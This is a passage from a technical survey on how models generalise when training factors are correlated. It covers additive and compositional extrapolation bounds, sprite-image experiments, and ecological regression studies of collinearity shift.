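| Half-width w | Correlation ρ | Best guaranteed error | Share of the error at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 0.80 | 0.020L² | 24% |
| 0.12 | about 0.97 | 0.050L² | 60% |
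| 0.05 | about 0.995 | 0.068L² | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.083L² | 100% |

The value at ρ = 1 equals the whole variance of the target L·z1. The value does not plateau as ρ increases, and most of the increase has occurred by ρ = 0.97. With the mixture at the same correlation, however, copying the exact label of the nearest of 300 scattered points gives an error of at most about 0.001L², and more data would reduce it further.

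Training density can also fade gradually, so that the ratio of test density to training density is finite everywhere but has no upper limit. In *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Zamolodtchikov (2026) handles such cases by averaging p^(−γ) over the test distribution, where p is the training density. The integrability index γ* is the value of γ above which this average is infinite. For two factors and a target of limited slope, the error of a form of nearest-neighbour regression falls at least about as fast as the slower of n^(−γ*) and n^(−1/2). An unbounded ratio therefore does not slow learning as long as γ* is above one half.

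Suppose the sum and difference of the two factors follow independent Laplace distributions, whose densities fall off exponentially on both sides of zero. The factors have the same variances in training and test, but their correlation is ρ in training and zero in the test. The index is then γ* = √(1 − ρ). The usual rate holds up to ρ = 0.75. At ρ = 0.97 the guaranteed exponent is only 0.17, and cutting the error to a tenth can take about 600,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times at ρ = 0. For the band, the index is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement with more data.

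Zamolodtchikov's theorem requires the probability near each point to be roughly proportional to the density at that point. Laplace distributions meet this condition, but the tails of Gaussians fall too steeply to meet it.

### Two rules that agree on the diagonal

Simple formulas run into the same problem as slope-limited functions, which can be rather contrived. For example, the targets z1z2 and (z1² + z2²)/2 differ by (z1 − z2)²/2, which is zero on the diagonal, at most w²/2 in the band, and 1/2 at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0). On uniformly sampled test inputs, their mean squared difference is 1/60, about a third of the variance of z1z2. A learner that picks the second target when the first is correct therefore explains only 66% of the variance.

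Suppose the labels contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner chooses whichever of the two formulas fits better. The table gives the approximate number of examples the learner needs to choose correctly about 97% of the time.

| Training data | ρ | Mean squared difference in training | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band, w = 0.30 | about 0.80 | 0.00036 | 430 |
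| Band, w = 0.12 | about 0.97 | 0.00001 | 15,500 |
| Mixture, ε = 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0005 | a few hundred |
| Band, w = 0.05 | about 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 500,000 |

In a narrow band, the number of training examples needed to tell two nonlinear rules apart grows as 1/(1 − ρ)². For two linear rules it grows only as 1/(1 − ρ), because a slope across the band is much easier to detect than a curve. Nonlinear models may therefore need far more data than linear ones before their performance levels off, even when only two candidates remain.

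### Additive targets

An additive model is a sum of functions that each take one factor, such as f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2). The formula (z1² + z2²)/2 is additive but z1z2 is not, so if the target is known to be additive, a learner can rule out the product without any data.

Additivity also fills in the missing regions. For any additive function and any rectangle in the square, three corners determine the fourth:

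f(a, d) = f(a, c) + f(b, d) − f(b, c).

When a small rectangle has three corners inside the band, their values determine the value at the fourth corner, just outside the band. The same step with larger rectangles then uses these new values to give values further out, and so on up to the corners of the square. If the target is known exactly in the band, this works for any w above zero.

Small errors build up with each step outside the band. With one factor held fixed, the learner can move the other across the full width of the band, from w below the fixed value to w above it. At w = 0.12, four such steps are enough to reach the corner (0, 1) from the edge of the band. If the model is off by at most δ everywhere in the band, its error at that corner is at most 9δ, with 2δ from each step and δ from the starting point. A narrower band requires more steps.

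A more useful bound concerns the mean squared error. Suppose both the target and the model are additive, and that each factor has the same marginal distribution in training and test. The model's error at a point is then c + e1(z1) + e2(z2), where c is a constant and e1 and e2 average zero. Write V1 and V2 for their variances. If the test factors are independent, the test error is

c² + V1 + V2.

In training, the same expression gains a covariance term:

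c² + V1 + V2 + 2Cov(e1, e2).

A negative covariance lets the two component errors cancel in training, and the cancellation disappears in the test. The maximal correlation m limits how far this can go. It is the highest correlation that any function of one factor can have with any function of the other. The covariance is therefore at least −m√(V1V2), which is at least −m(V1 + V2)/2. Substituting this into the training error gives

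test error ≤ training error/(1 − m).

For two jointly Gaussian factors, the maximal correlation m is |ρ|, so no nonlinear transformation can make them more strongly correlated than they already are. *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models* (Guo and Zhang, 2019) cites this result from Lancaster (1957) and extends it to many variables. With m = |ρ|, the test error is at most 33 times the training error at ρ = 0.97 and at most 100 times at ρ = 0.99.

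The proof expands each function in Hermite polynomials. The polynomials of degree k in the two factors have correlation ρ^k, so opposite errors in f1 and f2 grow less when their degree is higher. At ρ = 0.97, opposite errors in the slopes grow by the full factor of 33, those of degree two by 17, and those of degree ten by 4. Allowing nonlinear component functions therefore makes the worst case no worse than it is for a linear model.

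The additive bound does not change when each factor is rescaled, because any function of a rescaled factor is also a function of the original. Rescaling each Gaussian factor to be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a training distribution with uniform marginals that is still correlated. The ratio of the uniform test density to this training density is unbounded near the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the standard density-ratio bound gives no finite guarantee. The additive bound is still 33 when the underlying Gaussian correlation is 0.97.

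With more than two Gaussian factors of unit variance, the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix replaces 1 − m in Guo and Zhang's inequality. If every pair has correlation ρ, this eigenvalue is 1 − ρ for any number of factors. Ten factors with ρ = 0.5 fill only a tenth of the volume that uncorrelated factors would, but the error of an additive model at most doubles, so loss of volume is a poor guide to the difficulty of an additive problem.

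The bound is also finite for the band, even though its density ratio is infinite. At w = 0.12, the band's maximal correlation is about 0.973, slightly above its ρ. Its marginal densities also fall towards the ends, which can add another factor of up to 3.5. Together these limit the error on a uniform test to roughly 130 times the training error. This guarantee is loose, but a model that fits the band to one part in 10,000 would still do well over the whole square.

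The bound is a multiple of the training error, so a better fit keeps it useful at higher correlations. If an additive model leaves 0.1% of the target's variance unexplained in training and the factors are Gaussian, the bound on the unexplained share in the test is 0.5% at ρ = 0.8, 3% at 0.97, 10% at 0.99 and 100% at 0.999. A model that left 3% unexplained in training would have no useful guarantee by ρ = 0.97. An exact fit would guarantee zero test error at every ρ below 1, but there is no guarantee at ρ = 1.

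### Changing marginals and less regular data

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a closely related theorem for models that are sums of arbitrary functions f_i(x_i), where each x_i is a feature or a subset of the features. They assume that the marginal distribution of each x_i does not shift significantly between training and test, but allow the joint distribution to shift. Such models can extrapolate to unseen distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue is not too large. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, the result covers discrete or Gaussian features.

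For two factors of unit variance, the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so Dong and Ma's condition weakens as ρ approaches 1, just as the factor 1/(1 − m) grows. Their theorem is broader in one way, since the test factors need not be independent. The derivation above extends to that case with a bound of 2/(1 − m) times the training error, which holds for any dependence between the two test factors as long as the marginals stay the same.

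The restriction to particular kinds of features matters because, without it, a well-conditioned covariance does not guarantee accuracy outside the covered region. If z1 varies symmetrically around zero and z2 = z1², the two are uncorrelated, but the component errors z1² and −z2 cancel at every training point. An additive model with a perfect training score can therefore still be badly wrong elsewhere, even though ρ = 0 and m = 1.

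Simchowitz and colleagues also study additive targets but allow the marginals to change. They split the prediction into f(x) + g(y), where f belongs to a simple class of functions and g to a richer one. Part of any error in f may be harmless in training because g can offset it, and they count only the part that no function of y could offset. Writing R_f for that part and R for the total training error, they show that

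test error ≤ 2(ν_xy·R_f + ν_y·R),

where ν_xy is the largest density ratio for the two features jointly and ν_y the largest for y alone.

In the mixture at ε = 0.03, ν_xy is 33 and ν_y is 1, since both marginals are uniform in training and test. If R_f is 1% of the training error, the test error is at most 2.7 times the training error instead of 33 times. Most of the paper is devoted to proving that ordinary training learns the simple component this much more accurately. In its experiments on synthetic data, images and imitation learning, networks consistently generalised better under shifts in simple features than under shifts in complex ones. The harm from a correlation may therefore depend on which factor is hard to learn as well as on ρ.

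All of these guarantees fail if the target is not additive. Suppose the target is z1z2 and we train an additive model on a narrow band. The model ends up close to (z1² + z2²)/2, with a mean squared error of about 0.00001 in the band and 1/60 on the uniform test. The additive function (z1 + z2)/2 − 1/4 has a lower uniform test error, 1/144, but training does not produce this function because it fits the band much less well.

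### Known nonlinear composition

Images are seldom sums of their parts, since objects hide one another. Wiedemer and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the target has the form

f(z) = C(φ1(z1), …, φK(zK)).

Each component function φk turns one group of factors into an intermediate result, and the composition function C combines the results. In the paper's example, z1 and z2 each describe the position, shape, size and colour of one sprite, a small figure. Each φk draws its sprite on a separate canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. The model is given C but must learn each φk.

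One of the theorem's two conditions on the training data is compositional support. It requires each component to take the same set of values in training as in the test, but those values can appear in any combination. The band, the mixture and even the diagonal alone satisfy this condition.

Sufficient support requires the training support to lie in an open set, so that one can measure how the output changes as each factor varies. It also requires, for each value of each component, a finite set of training points that share that value and together give full information about the component. Formally, the derivatives of C with respect to that component's intermediate result, summed over these points, must have full rank.

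A model that matches the target exactly on the training support also matches it on every recombination if C is differentiable and does not change arbitrarily fast, the component functions are smooth, and the model's components agree with the true ones at some starting point.

The proof recovers each φk from its derivative. By the chain rule, the change in the output as z_k varies equals the derivative of C with respect to component k, times the derivative of φk. The training data determine the change in the output and C is known, so one can solve for the derivative of φk given enough points that share the same z_k. Compositional support ensures that this is possible at every value of z_k used in the test. Integrating the derivative from the starting point gives φk, and C then gives the output for any combination. Wiedemer and colleagues use the derivatives only in the proof, and train their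 models on ordinary pairs of factors and images.

How much coverage is enough depends on the composition function C, as occlusion shows. If the training data lie in a thin band around the diagonal, the two sprites always have similar positions, and the front one covers much of the one behind. A hidden pixel of the rear sprite does not affect the image, so the derivative of C with respect to it is zero. The model can learn the rear sprite only if, for each setting of that sprite, the front one moves enough to leave every rear pixel visible at least once. When C is addition, no pixels are hidden, so a band of any width is enough.

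Knowing C also settles the choice between z1z2 and (z1² + z2²)/2. If C is multiplication, its derivative with respect to one component is the value of the other, which is nonzero almost everywhere in the band, so the band has sufficient support and z1z2 extends to the whole square. If C is addition, (z1² + z2²)/2 extends instead. Each guarantee is valid given its own C, but the two predictions differ by 1/2 at the far corners, so the prediction there depends mostly on which C the designer chose.

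### The sprite experiments

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on 64 × 64 pixel images of two sprites, using 100,000 training images and averaging over five runs. The compositional model draws each sprite with its own network and combines the results with a smooth version of occlusion. The unstructured model is a single network with about as many parameters. In the "orthogonal" training sets, one sprite stays in a base configuration while the other varies freely. In the "diagonal" sets, the two sprites have similar properties.

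The table gives R² over the whole space of combinations. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training combinations | Model | R² over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random, whole space | Unstructured | 0.931 |
| Random, whole space | Compositional | 0.957 |
| Orthogonal | Unstructured | −0.500 |
| Orthogonal | Compositional | 0.951 |
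| Orthogonal, with a gap | Compositional | 0.895 |
| Diagonal, broad | Compositional | 0.955 |
| Diagonal | Compositional | 0.945 |
| Diagonal, narrow | Compositional | 0.589 |
| Orthogonal | Compositional, with transparency | 0.979 |

The unstructured model scored 0.948 on new images from its own orthogonal training distribution, so the new combinations, rather than a poor fit, caused its score to fall to −0.500. When trained on data from the whole space, it performed almost as well as the compositional model, so the compositional structure mattered mainly where combinations were missing. The experiment did not include an unstructured model trained on diagonal data, so it does not show how ordinary networks respond to a narrowing band.

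Across the three diagonal sets, R² falls by 0.01 from the broad band to the middle band and by 0.36 from the middle band to the narrow band. One would expect this pattern if performance holds up until parts of the rear sprite are permanently hidden. But the narrow band's result is noisy, with a spread of 0.28 across the five runs. Its error on the training distribution was also 2.5 times the middle band's, so a poor fit to the training data may explain some of the drop in R². The gap was larger over the whole space, though, where the narrow band's error was 7.5 times the middle band's.

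When the researchers removed a range of one sprite's horizontal positions from the orthogonal set, errors appeared in exactly that range. This is evidence that compositional support is required. R² fell only to 0.895, so a failure confined to one range can be hard to detect from an average score.

The transparency variant fits the theory least well. Each component network also produced a transparency value for every pixel, and a standard blending formula combined the two layers. Fully transparent pixels have zero derivative, so no training set can meet the rank condition for this composition function. The model nevertheless generalised better than any other in the table. The conditions are sufficient but evidently not necessary, so failing one does not by itself predict that a model will fail to generalise.

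### Unknown composition

The theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues assumes that the designer knows C, the function that combines the parts. This is often roughly true for scenes made of objects, but they acknowledge that in language, for example, the model would have to learn C.

One way to relax the requirement is to limit the kind of interaction without specifying it. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) orders target functions by how strongly separate groups of factors interact. Additive functions are near the bottom of this order, and the next levels add polynomial terms that mix the groups. For example, the target might be an additive part plus c·z1z2, with c unknown. Then c is the target's mixed second derivative, which can be computed from exact data in a band of any width. With noisy labels, the earlier figure of 15,500 examples at ρ = 0.97 indicates how many are needed to estimate even this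 one coefficient.

Random variation can provide information about interactions that the inputs do not. In the single-drug problem treated in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, the training points lie only on two crossing lines. The model adds noise inside an unknown nonlinear function, for example g(x1 + x2 + noise). When a patient takes one unit of a single drug, the noise sometimes raises the argument of g to 2, which is its average value when a patient takes one unit of each drug. The spread of responses to single drugs therefore contains information about the effect of the combination.

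Šola, Shen and Bühlmann prove that such data determine the response to every combination within the tested dose ranges. The proof requires the interaction part to rise or fall strictly with the noise, and the model to learn the full distribution of responses instead of just the mean. It does not apply if the noise enters after the nonlinear function, as most regression models assume. Their neural-network implementation of the method also does not enforce every assumption of the theorem.

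For tasks with a finite number of possible values, Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, with a proof checked in the Lean theorem prover. The designer needs to know only which parts feed into which, and the model can learn what each part computes. Li's example is the exclusive-or of three bits, where the model first combines x1 and x2 into an intermediate value z and then combines z with x3. (The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.)

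Training covers six of the eight inputs and omits 100 and 110, but it includes both steps needed for 100. The first part must combine 1 and 0 to give z = 1, which it has already done for the training input 101. The second part must then combine z = 1 with x3 = 0, which it has done for 010.

This chain works only if the network represents z = 1 in the same way whether it came from 10 or from 01. If the code for z also records which bits produced it, the second part of the network receives an input that was absent from its training. Li therefore requires the code for z to distinguish different values of z and carry no other information. The proof that this condition is necessary assumes that a model can provably generalise only if its parts were trained on all the inputs they receive at test time, or if some equivalent constraint holds. A model that violates the condition may still generalise,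 but this is not guaranteed.

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) uses the same idea of local familiarity in a theorem about combinations of discrete concepts that act through a network of continuous latent variables. The theorem covers a new combination if, for each latent variable, the values of the variables that directly influence it stay within a range that some training combination produced. That training combination can differ from one latent variable to the next, so the condition can be much easier to satisfy than requiring the whole combination to resemble a single training example.

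Models often have trouble combining the parts they have learned. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies language models that learn to reason from worked examples, and notes that a new prompt can make familiar skills interact in unfamiliar ways even after the model has learned each skill. The researchers withheld skills and later restored them through examples of each skill alone. This was not enough for deeper combinations, which required examples that used the skills together.

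### Inexact fits and indirect access to the factors

Wiedemer and colleagues require an exact match on the training distribution and leave a bound for models that come close to future work. For additive targets, the factor 1/(1 − m) provides such a bound, and it shows that near ρ = 1 a close fit to the training distribution can guarantee very little about accuracy on uniform test inputs. Li's theorem also assumes correct training predictions, but with finitely many values a small numerical error need not change the answer, so errors do not build up from one step to the next as they do in the staircase across the band. This may be a reason to expect better recombination in discrete tasks than in continuous ones, although Li's argument is purely theoretical.

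The sprite models also receive the exact factors, which most models do not. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that image generators recombine factors less well when the factor values given in training are rounded or incomplete. The paper links this to sufficient support, since coarse values blur the variation that the proof relies on, but calls the link suggestive because the theorem does not cover corrupted inputs.

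A model that must infer the factors from images may also fail at reading the image, before it recombines any factors. *AnyGoal* (2026), which studies models that predict how a physical scene will change, points out that an image can be unlike anything in the training set even when each of its factor values is familiar. It therefore separately tests predictors that receive the true physical state.

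A model that infers the factors perfectly on the training images may still infer them incorrectly elsewhere. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) shows that guaranteeing correct inference there also requires restricting the model's behaviour outside the training domain. The restriction can apply to a decoder, which maps factors to images, or to an encoder, which maps images to factors. Whether a designer can build it in depends on the structure of the true functions.

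Training may not find a model that recombines concepts correctly, even if one exists. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) analyses linear classifiers that read concepts from a fixed internal code. When each concept has two values, classifiers trained by gradient descent work reliably on new combinations if the code is a sum of one vector per concept and the directions for different concepts are at right angles. When concepts have more values, classifiers that work on every combination can be constructed if each concept's contribution can be recovered from the code, but gradient descent may not find them.

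## Regression simulations and field data with correlated predictors

Ecologists often fit a model in one region or period and apply it in another, where temperature and rainfall may be related differently. They therefore have a practical reason to ask which methods cope best with correlated inputs. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2013), in *Collinearity*, compared 23 methods on 4,000 simulated data sets. They tested every fitted model on data with the same correlations, with altered correlations and with none. (Collinearity is the statistical term for linear dependence among a model's inputs, which statisticians call predictors.)

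### How the simulation worked

Each data set had 1,000 examples and 21 predictors. Twenty of the predictors formed four clusters of five, and the other was unrelated to the rest. The researchers drew the first predictor in each cluster from a uniform distribution, then made each later one by adding random noise to the one before it. They then rescaled all the predictors to the same mean and variance.

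A single parameter controlled the noise at eight levels, from 0.5 down to 0.002. If this parameter is the standard deviation of the noise, the correlation between the first two predictors in a cluster is 0.50 at the highest noise level, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.985 at the next three, and above 0.997 at the four lowest. In that case, most of the simulation used almost perfectly correlated predictors.

The response was 25 plus one of five formulas, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the table, A, B and C are predictors from different clusters and U is the unrelated predictor.

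| Relationship | Formula |
|---|---|
| One linear effect | A |
| Many linear effects, some from the same cluster | A1 + A2 + B1 + B2 + C + U |
| Three curved effects | A − A² + B − B² + C − C² |
| An interaction | A + U + A·U |
| Two curved effects and an interaction | A + A² + U + U² + A·U |

The simulations used 100 data sets for each combination of formula and level, and each fitted model was evaluated on five test sets. The first had the same correlations as the training data, the second had slightly stronger ones and the third had slightly weaker ones. In the fourth, only the high values were less correlated than in training. In the fifth, all 21 predictors were independent, so it is the closest equivalent of the uniform test.

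The main score was the root mean squared error (RMSE), which on average cannot fall below the noise level of 0.5. For the first formula, when predictors within a cluster are almost perfectly correlated, rules that are indistinguishable in training can have very different errors on independent predictors.

| Rule the model has learned | RMSE, training correlations | RMSE, independent predictors |
|---|---|---|
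| The correct predictor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal weight on two predictors, one of them correct | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Equal weight on all five in the cluster | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Always the average response | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| One wrong predictor from the cluster | 0.50 | 1.50 |

### Which methods held up

When the test data had the same correlations as the training data, most methods did well, and higher collinearity did not generally worsen their performance. Slightly stronger or weaker correlations in the test data made little difference. Errors rose substantially and became much more variable when the correlation weakened only at high values or disappeared.

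Dormann and colleagues plot the errors, ordering the methods by median error across all formulas and levels. The table gives the ranks of some of the 23 methods, where 1 is the best.

| Method | Rank, training correlations | Rank, independent predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold selection at 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Lasso | 10 | 3 |
| Ridge | 9 | 4 |
| Generalised additive model | 14 | 6 |
| Stepwise linear regression | 7 | 10 |
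| Partial least squares | 15 | 12 |
| Random forest | 20 | 15 |
| Principal component regression | 13 | 17 |
| Boosted regression trees | 22 | 18 |
| Clustering (Hoeffding/Ward) | 6 | 19 |

Threshold selection is the simplest method in the table. When two predictors have an absolute correlation above 0.7, it drops the one that predicts the response less well by itself. A variant with a threshold of 0.4 ranked first on both tests. The clustering method keeps the most central predictor of each cluster, regardless of its relation to the response. This works while the predictors in the cluster stay correlated, but the central predictor is usually not the one that affects the response.

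The methods also differed in how much collinearity they could tolerate. Dormann and colleagues measured collinearity by the condition number, the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For two predictors, this is the length of the data cloud divided by its width. Almost all methods tolerated condition numbers below 10. Stepwise regression began to deteriorate at about 10, and several latent-variable methods, which replace the predictors with a few combinations of them, at about 30. When tested on independent predictors, the lasso, additive models, random forests and boosted trees tolerated condition numbers up to about 150–200. Threshold selection, ridge and a piecewise-linear method called MARS had the lowest errors at the highest condition numbers.

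For most methods, the decline therefore begins only when predictors are very highly correlated. If we interpret the noise parameter as described earlier, a condition number of 150 corresponds to a correlation above 0.999 between the first two predictors in a cluster.

A regression given the correct formula fitted almost perfectly throughout, and Dormann and colleagues conclude that collinearity does no harm when the form of the relationship is known. But four of their five formulas use at most one predictor from each cluster, so a regression given one of those formulas has no correlated predictors to separate. When several correlated predictors affect the response, their coefficients still have inflated variance even when the formula is known.

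### Why ridge did well and more elaborate methods did not

Stepwise regression had to choose from 252 candidate terms: 21 linear, 21 squared and 210 products of two predictors. When predictors are almost perfectly correlated, it can easily keep the wrong member of a cluster, which is the worst mistake in the table of rules above. Ridge spreads the weight over similar predictors, which is a less serious mistake, and limits the effect of label noise. The implementation that Dormann and colleagues used also included some of the lasso's penalty, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, so the result can't be attributed to ridge alone.

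The simulation's design favoured threshold selection, as the researchers acknowledge. Except in the second formula, only one predictor per cluster affected the response, so keeping the best one was the right strategy. It was also feasible, because with 1,000 examples and this noise, comparing two single-predictor rules for the first formula identifies the correct one about 97% of the time even at a correlation of 0.998. If both predictors had mattered equally, dropping one would have been a serious error, and splitting the effect evenly between them, as ridge does, would have been correct.

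Most latent-variable methods, like principal component regression, discard the minor directions, which matter again once the correlation disappears. Partial least squares also uses the response to choose its combinations of predictors, but variation among the predictors still tends to dominate the choice. A method called dimension reduction, which also relies on the response, did better and rose from 18th place to 5th when the predictors were independent.

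Tree-based methods have a different weakness. A regression tree splits the data on one predictor at a time, and when five predictors are nearly identical, splitting on any of them works about equally well, so an ensemble of trees spreads its splits across all five. Random forests and boosted trees tolerated more collinearity than stepwise regression, but their error was higher to begin with. A method whose error changes little as collinearity rises can therefore still be mediocre at every level of collinearity.

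A worked example in the supplement shows that fit is a poor guide to these differences. Dormann and colleagues applied several methods to one mildly and one severely collinear data set, both generated with the fifth formula. All methods explained 89% to 91% of the variance in both sets. On the severely collinear set, only threshold selection and sequential regression identified the correct predictors. (Sequential regression ranks the predictors and removes from each whatever the higher-ranked ones already explain.) Stepwise regression chose the wrong member of the cluster, while ridge, random forests and boosted trees divided the effect among many predictors.

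### Where the 0.7 rule comes from

Before this study, researchers commonly avoided pairs of predictors with |r| > 0.7, where r is their sample correlation. Dormann and colleagues tested this rule against their results and called the threshold an appropriate indicator of when collinearity begins to severely distort a model and its predictions. They equate the threshold roughly with a condition number of 10, the level at which stepwise regression began to fail.

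This equivalence depends on having clusters of predictors. With only two, the usual warning levels are far apart:

| Warning level | Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.7 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Variance inflation factor above 10 | 0.95 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Condition number above 30 | 0.998 | 225 | 30 |

The effects of moderate correlations accumulate in a cluster of five predictors. At the second-mildest level of the simulation, correlations within a cluster range from about 0.59 to 0.91, and the condition number is about 8. At the next level, correlations range from 0.82 to 0.96, and the condition number is about 13. Problems begin somewhere between these two levels, so a correlation of 0.7 is a cautious estimate of where they start rather than a measured threshold.

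The simulation also could not show whether 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.4, because correlations were high within clusters and near zero between them, so both thresholds removed almost the same predictors. Following the rule does not make a model reliable when the correlations change. The rule best fit the results when the test correlations were similar to those in training. The researchers advise treating predictions under new correlations as unreliable unless the mechanism is well understood.

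### The effect of sample size

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for sample size. Medical and other applied researchers use the same limits for the variance inflation factor, typically 4 or 10, on samples ranging from fewer than 50 observations to many millions. The 2026 simulation by van der Lubbe and colleagues shows why one limit doesn't suit all these sample sizes.

For one coefficient, they measured the estimate's bias and average error, how often its confidence interval contained the true value, and how often the interval excluded zero (statistical power). They also recorded how often the whole 95% confidence interval lay within 0.189 of the true value, which they call precision assurance. They chose this margin so that precision assurance would be 80% with 1,000 observations and uncorrelated predictors.

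| Observations | Inflation factor at which precision assurance reaches 0% | Equivalent correlation of two predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.98 |
| 50,000 or more | not reached by 50 | above 0.99 |

At 1,000 observations, precision assurance drops to zero even though the typical error of the coefficient has grown only by a factor of 1.7. This happens because the interval has become wider than the permitted margin. A pass-or-fail score like this can turn a gradual loss of precision into an abrupt drop, and where the drop occurs depends on the margin as well as the correlation.

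Van der Lubbe and colleagues did not test prediction under either the training correlations or changed ones, but their results are relevant because a linear model's error on uncorrelated inputs depends directly on its coefficient errors. With enough data, a correctly specified linear model can therefore stay accurate on such inputs even when correlations in the training data are well above 0.7. This does not hold for a misspecified model. When the researchers left out a predictor that affected the response and was correlated with the rest, precision assurance fell to zero at an inflation factor of only about 1.1.

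### Collinearity shift in the field

Ecologists use the term "collinearity shift" for a change in the correlations among predictors between the data used to fit a model and the data it is applied to. *Disentangling interpolation and extrapolation uncertainties in ecologial niche models* (Engler and Rödder, 2012) illustrates the problem using winter and summer temperatures in North America. Suppose that cold winters limit where a species can live, but the model uses summer maximum temperature. Winter and summer temperatures are highly correlated in the training region, so summer temperature works as a substitute. In a region with the same summers but colder winters, the model will predict suitable habitat where the animals would die.

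Removing one of two correlated predictors does not help in this case, since the omitted predictor still acts on the species. Engler and Rödder propose a way to detect the change for any pair of measured variables. They fit a straight line to the two variables in the training region and map the places elsewhere that lie farther from this line than any training location. This amounts to looking for new values in the minor direction.

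Such shifts occur over time as well as between regions. In records from four American cities, Dormann and colleagues found that the correlation between daily temperature and precipitation varied by about 0.2 over decades and sometimes changed sign. The correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air was stronger, around 0.8, and varied by only 0.1. They attribute its stability to a direct physical link between the two. A high correlation may therefore be less likely to change than a moderate one, but a model that relies on it could lose more accuracy if it does change.

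In *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2019) measured the effect for 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials. They used Maxent, a program that estimates where a species is likely to occur by comparing the climate at known locations with that of the surrounding area. Each model used up to four of 19 climate variables. In one arrangement, the training and test locations were interspersed. In the other, the researchers trained on three geographic blocks and tested on a fourth.

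Moving to a new block reduced sensitivity, the share of known locations where the model predicted the species, from about 0.90 to 0.82. It also lowered the AUC from about 0.69 to 0.64. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a known location above a randomly chosen background point, so 0.5 is chance.)

A new block can differ from the training data in both its correlations and its climate. Feng and colleagues measured collinearity shift as the average absolute difference between the training and test correlations, and environmental novelty as the average distance of the test climates from the centre of the training climates. Across almost 5,000 models, an increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a fall of about 0.03 in sensitivity and 0.01 in AUC. The two measures were only weakly related among the transferred models, which makes it more plausible that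 each has a separate effect.

The separation is still incomplete. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance that Mesgaran and colleagues use, a straight-line distance from the centre does not distinguish familiar combinations of values from unfamiliar ones. The blocks may also differ in competitors, predators or record quality.

Excluding predictors with correlations above 0.7 had no measurable effect on performance in either arrangement. Threshold selection worked in the earlier simulation, but the procedure was different. Dormann and colleagues kept the better predictor of each correlated pair, while Feng and colleagues chose at random among variables that met the limit. The benefit in the simulation probably came from finding the right predictor, not from the lower correlation. Feng and colleagues add that Maxent already gives little weight to redundant variables.

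### Separating new combinations from new ranges

A simulation can change the correlation between predictors without changing their ranges, whereas real regions that differ in correlation never have exactly the same ranges. Chen, Liang and Feng varied correlation and range separately in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, a preprint revised in 2023. They trained linear models and random forests on 1,000 examples with three normally distributed predictors. In the high-collinearity setting, the three pairwise correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In the test data, they set the correlation between two of the predictors to 19 values from −0.9 to 0.9. To change the range, they raised the values of one predictor by 0.2 to 6 times its training range.

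Prediction errors doubled when the correlation changed by more than about 0.9, or when the values of one predictor rose by about 0.4 of its range. Larger increases in range soon raised errors far more than any change in correlation did. When the models were trained at high collinearity, the error of linear regression less than doubled for range increases of up to 0.4, compared with only 0.2 for random forests. The comparison favours linear regression because the researchers gave it the correct formula. Random forests are also at a disadvantage outside the training range because their predictions stay constant there.

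A doubled error can still be small. For a linear model with two predictors, 1,000 examples and the noise of 0.5 used here, the error measured against the noise-free response is about 0.02 if the training correlation of 0.9 persists and 0.05 if it disappears. Both errors are much smaller than the noise. The doubled error that Chen and colleagues reported may be similarly small if they also measured error against noise-free responses. Their threshold of 0.9 is therefore a guide to relative loss of accuracy and does not show that predictions become useless at that correlation.

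### What known truth adds

De Marco and Nóbrega (2018), in *Evaluating collinearity effects on species distribution models*, simulated species using real climate variables, so they knew which conditions each species required. Collinearity made the models less accurate and more uncertain, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. With real species, a researcher can measure a loss of accuracy but usually cannot tell whether the model relied on the wrong variable, because the species' true requirements are unknown.

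In one case study, Dormann and colleagues modelled the distribution of black grouse in Europe from climate variables with correlations as high as 0.95, and tested the models on 5,000 separate records. Random forests performed best and threshold selection was among the weaker methods, almost the reverse of their order in the simulation. The test records came from the same climate as the training records, so this ranking gives little indication of which model would do better if the correlations changed.

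In a second case study, on bird diversity in 224 countries, one method selected political stability and government effectiveness as its main predictors. The researchers rejected this result because it made no ecological sense. Researchers can identify such a mistake directly in a simulation, but the ranking of methods then depends on which true relationship they chose to simulate, as the success of threshold selection shows.

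## Multi-task networks trained on increasingly correlated factors

The regression methods in the ecological simulations received every predictor directly, whereas a neural network usually has to extract the factors from inputs that mix them. Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on such mixed inputs and varied the correlation between two factors. On uniformly sampled tests, performance stayed high up to ρ = 0.97 and fell sharply at ρ = 1. However, they measured performance with a linear probe fitted after training, which can hide errors in the network's own outputs.

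### Two factors and 24 questions

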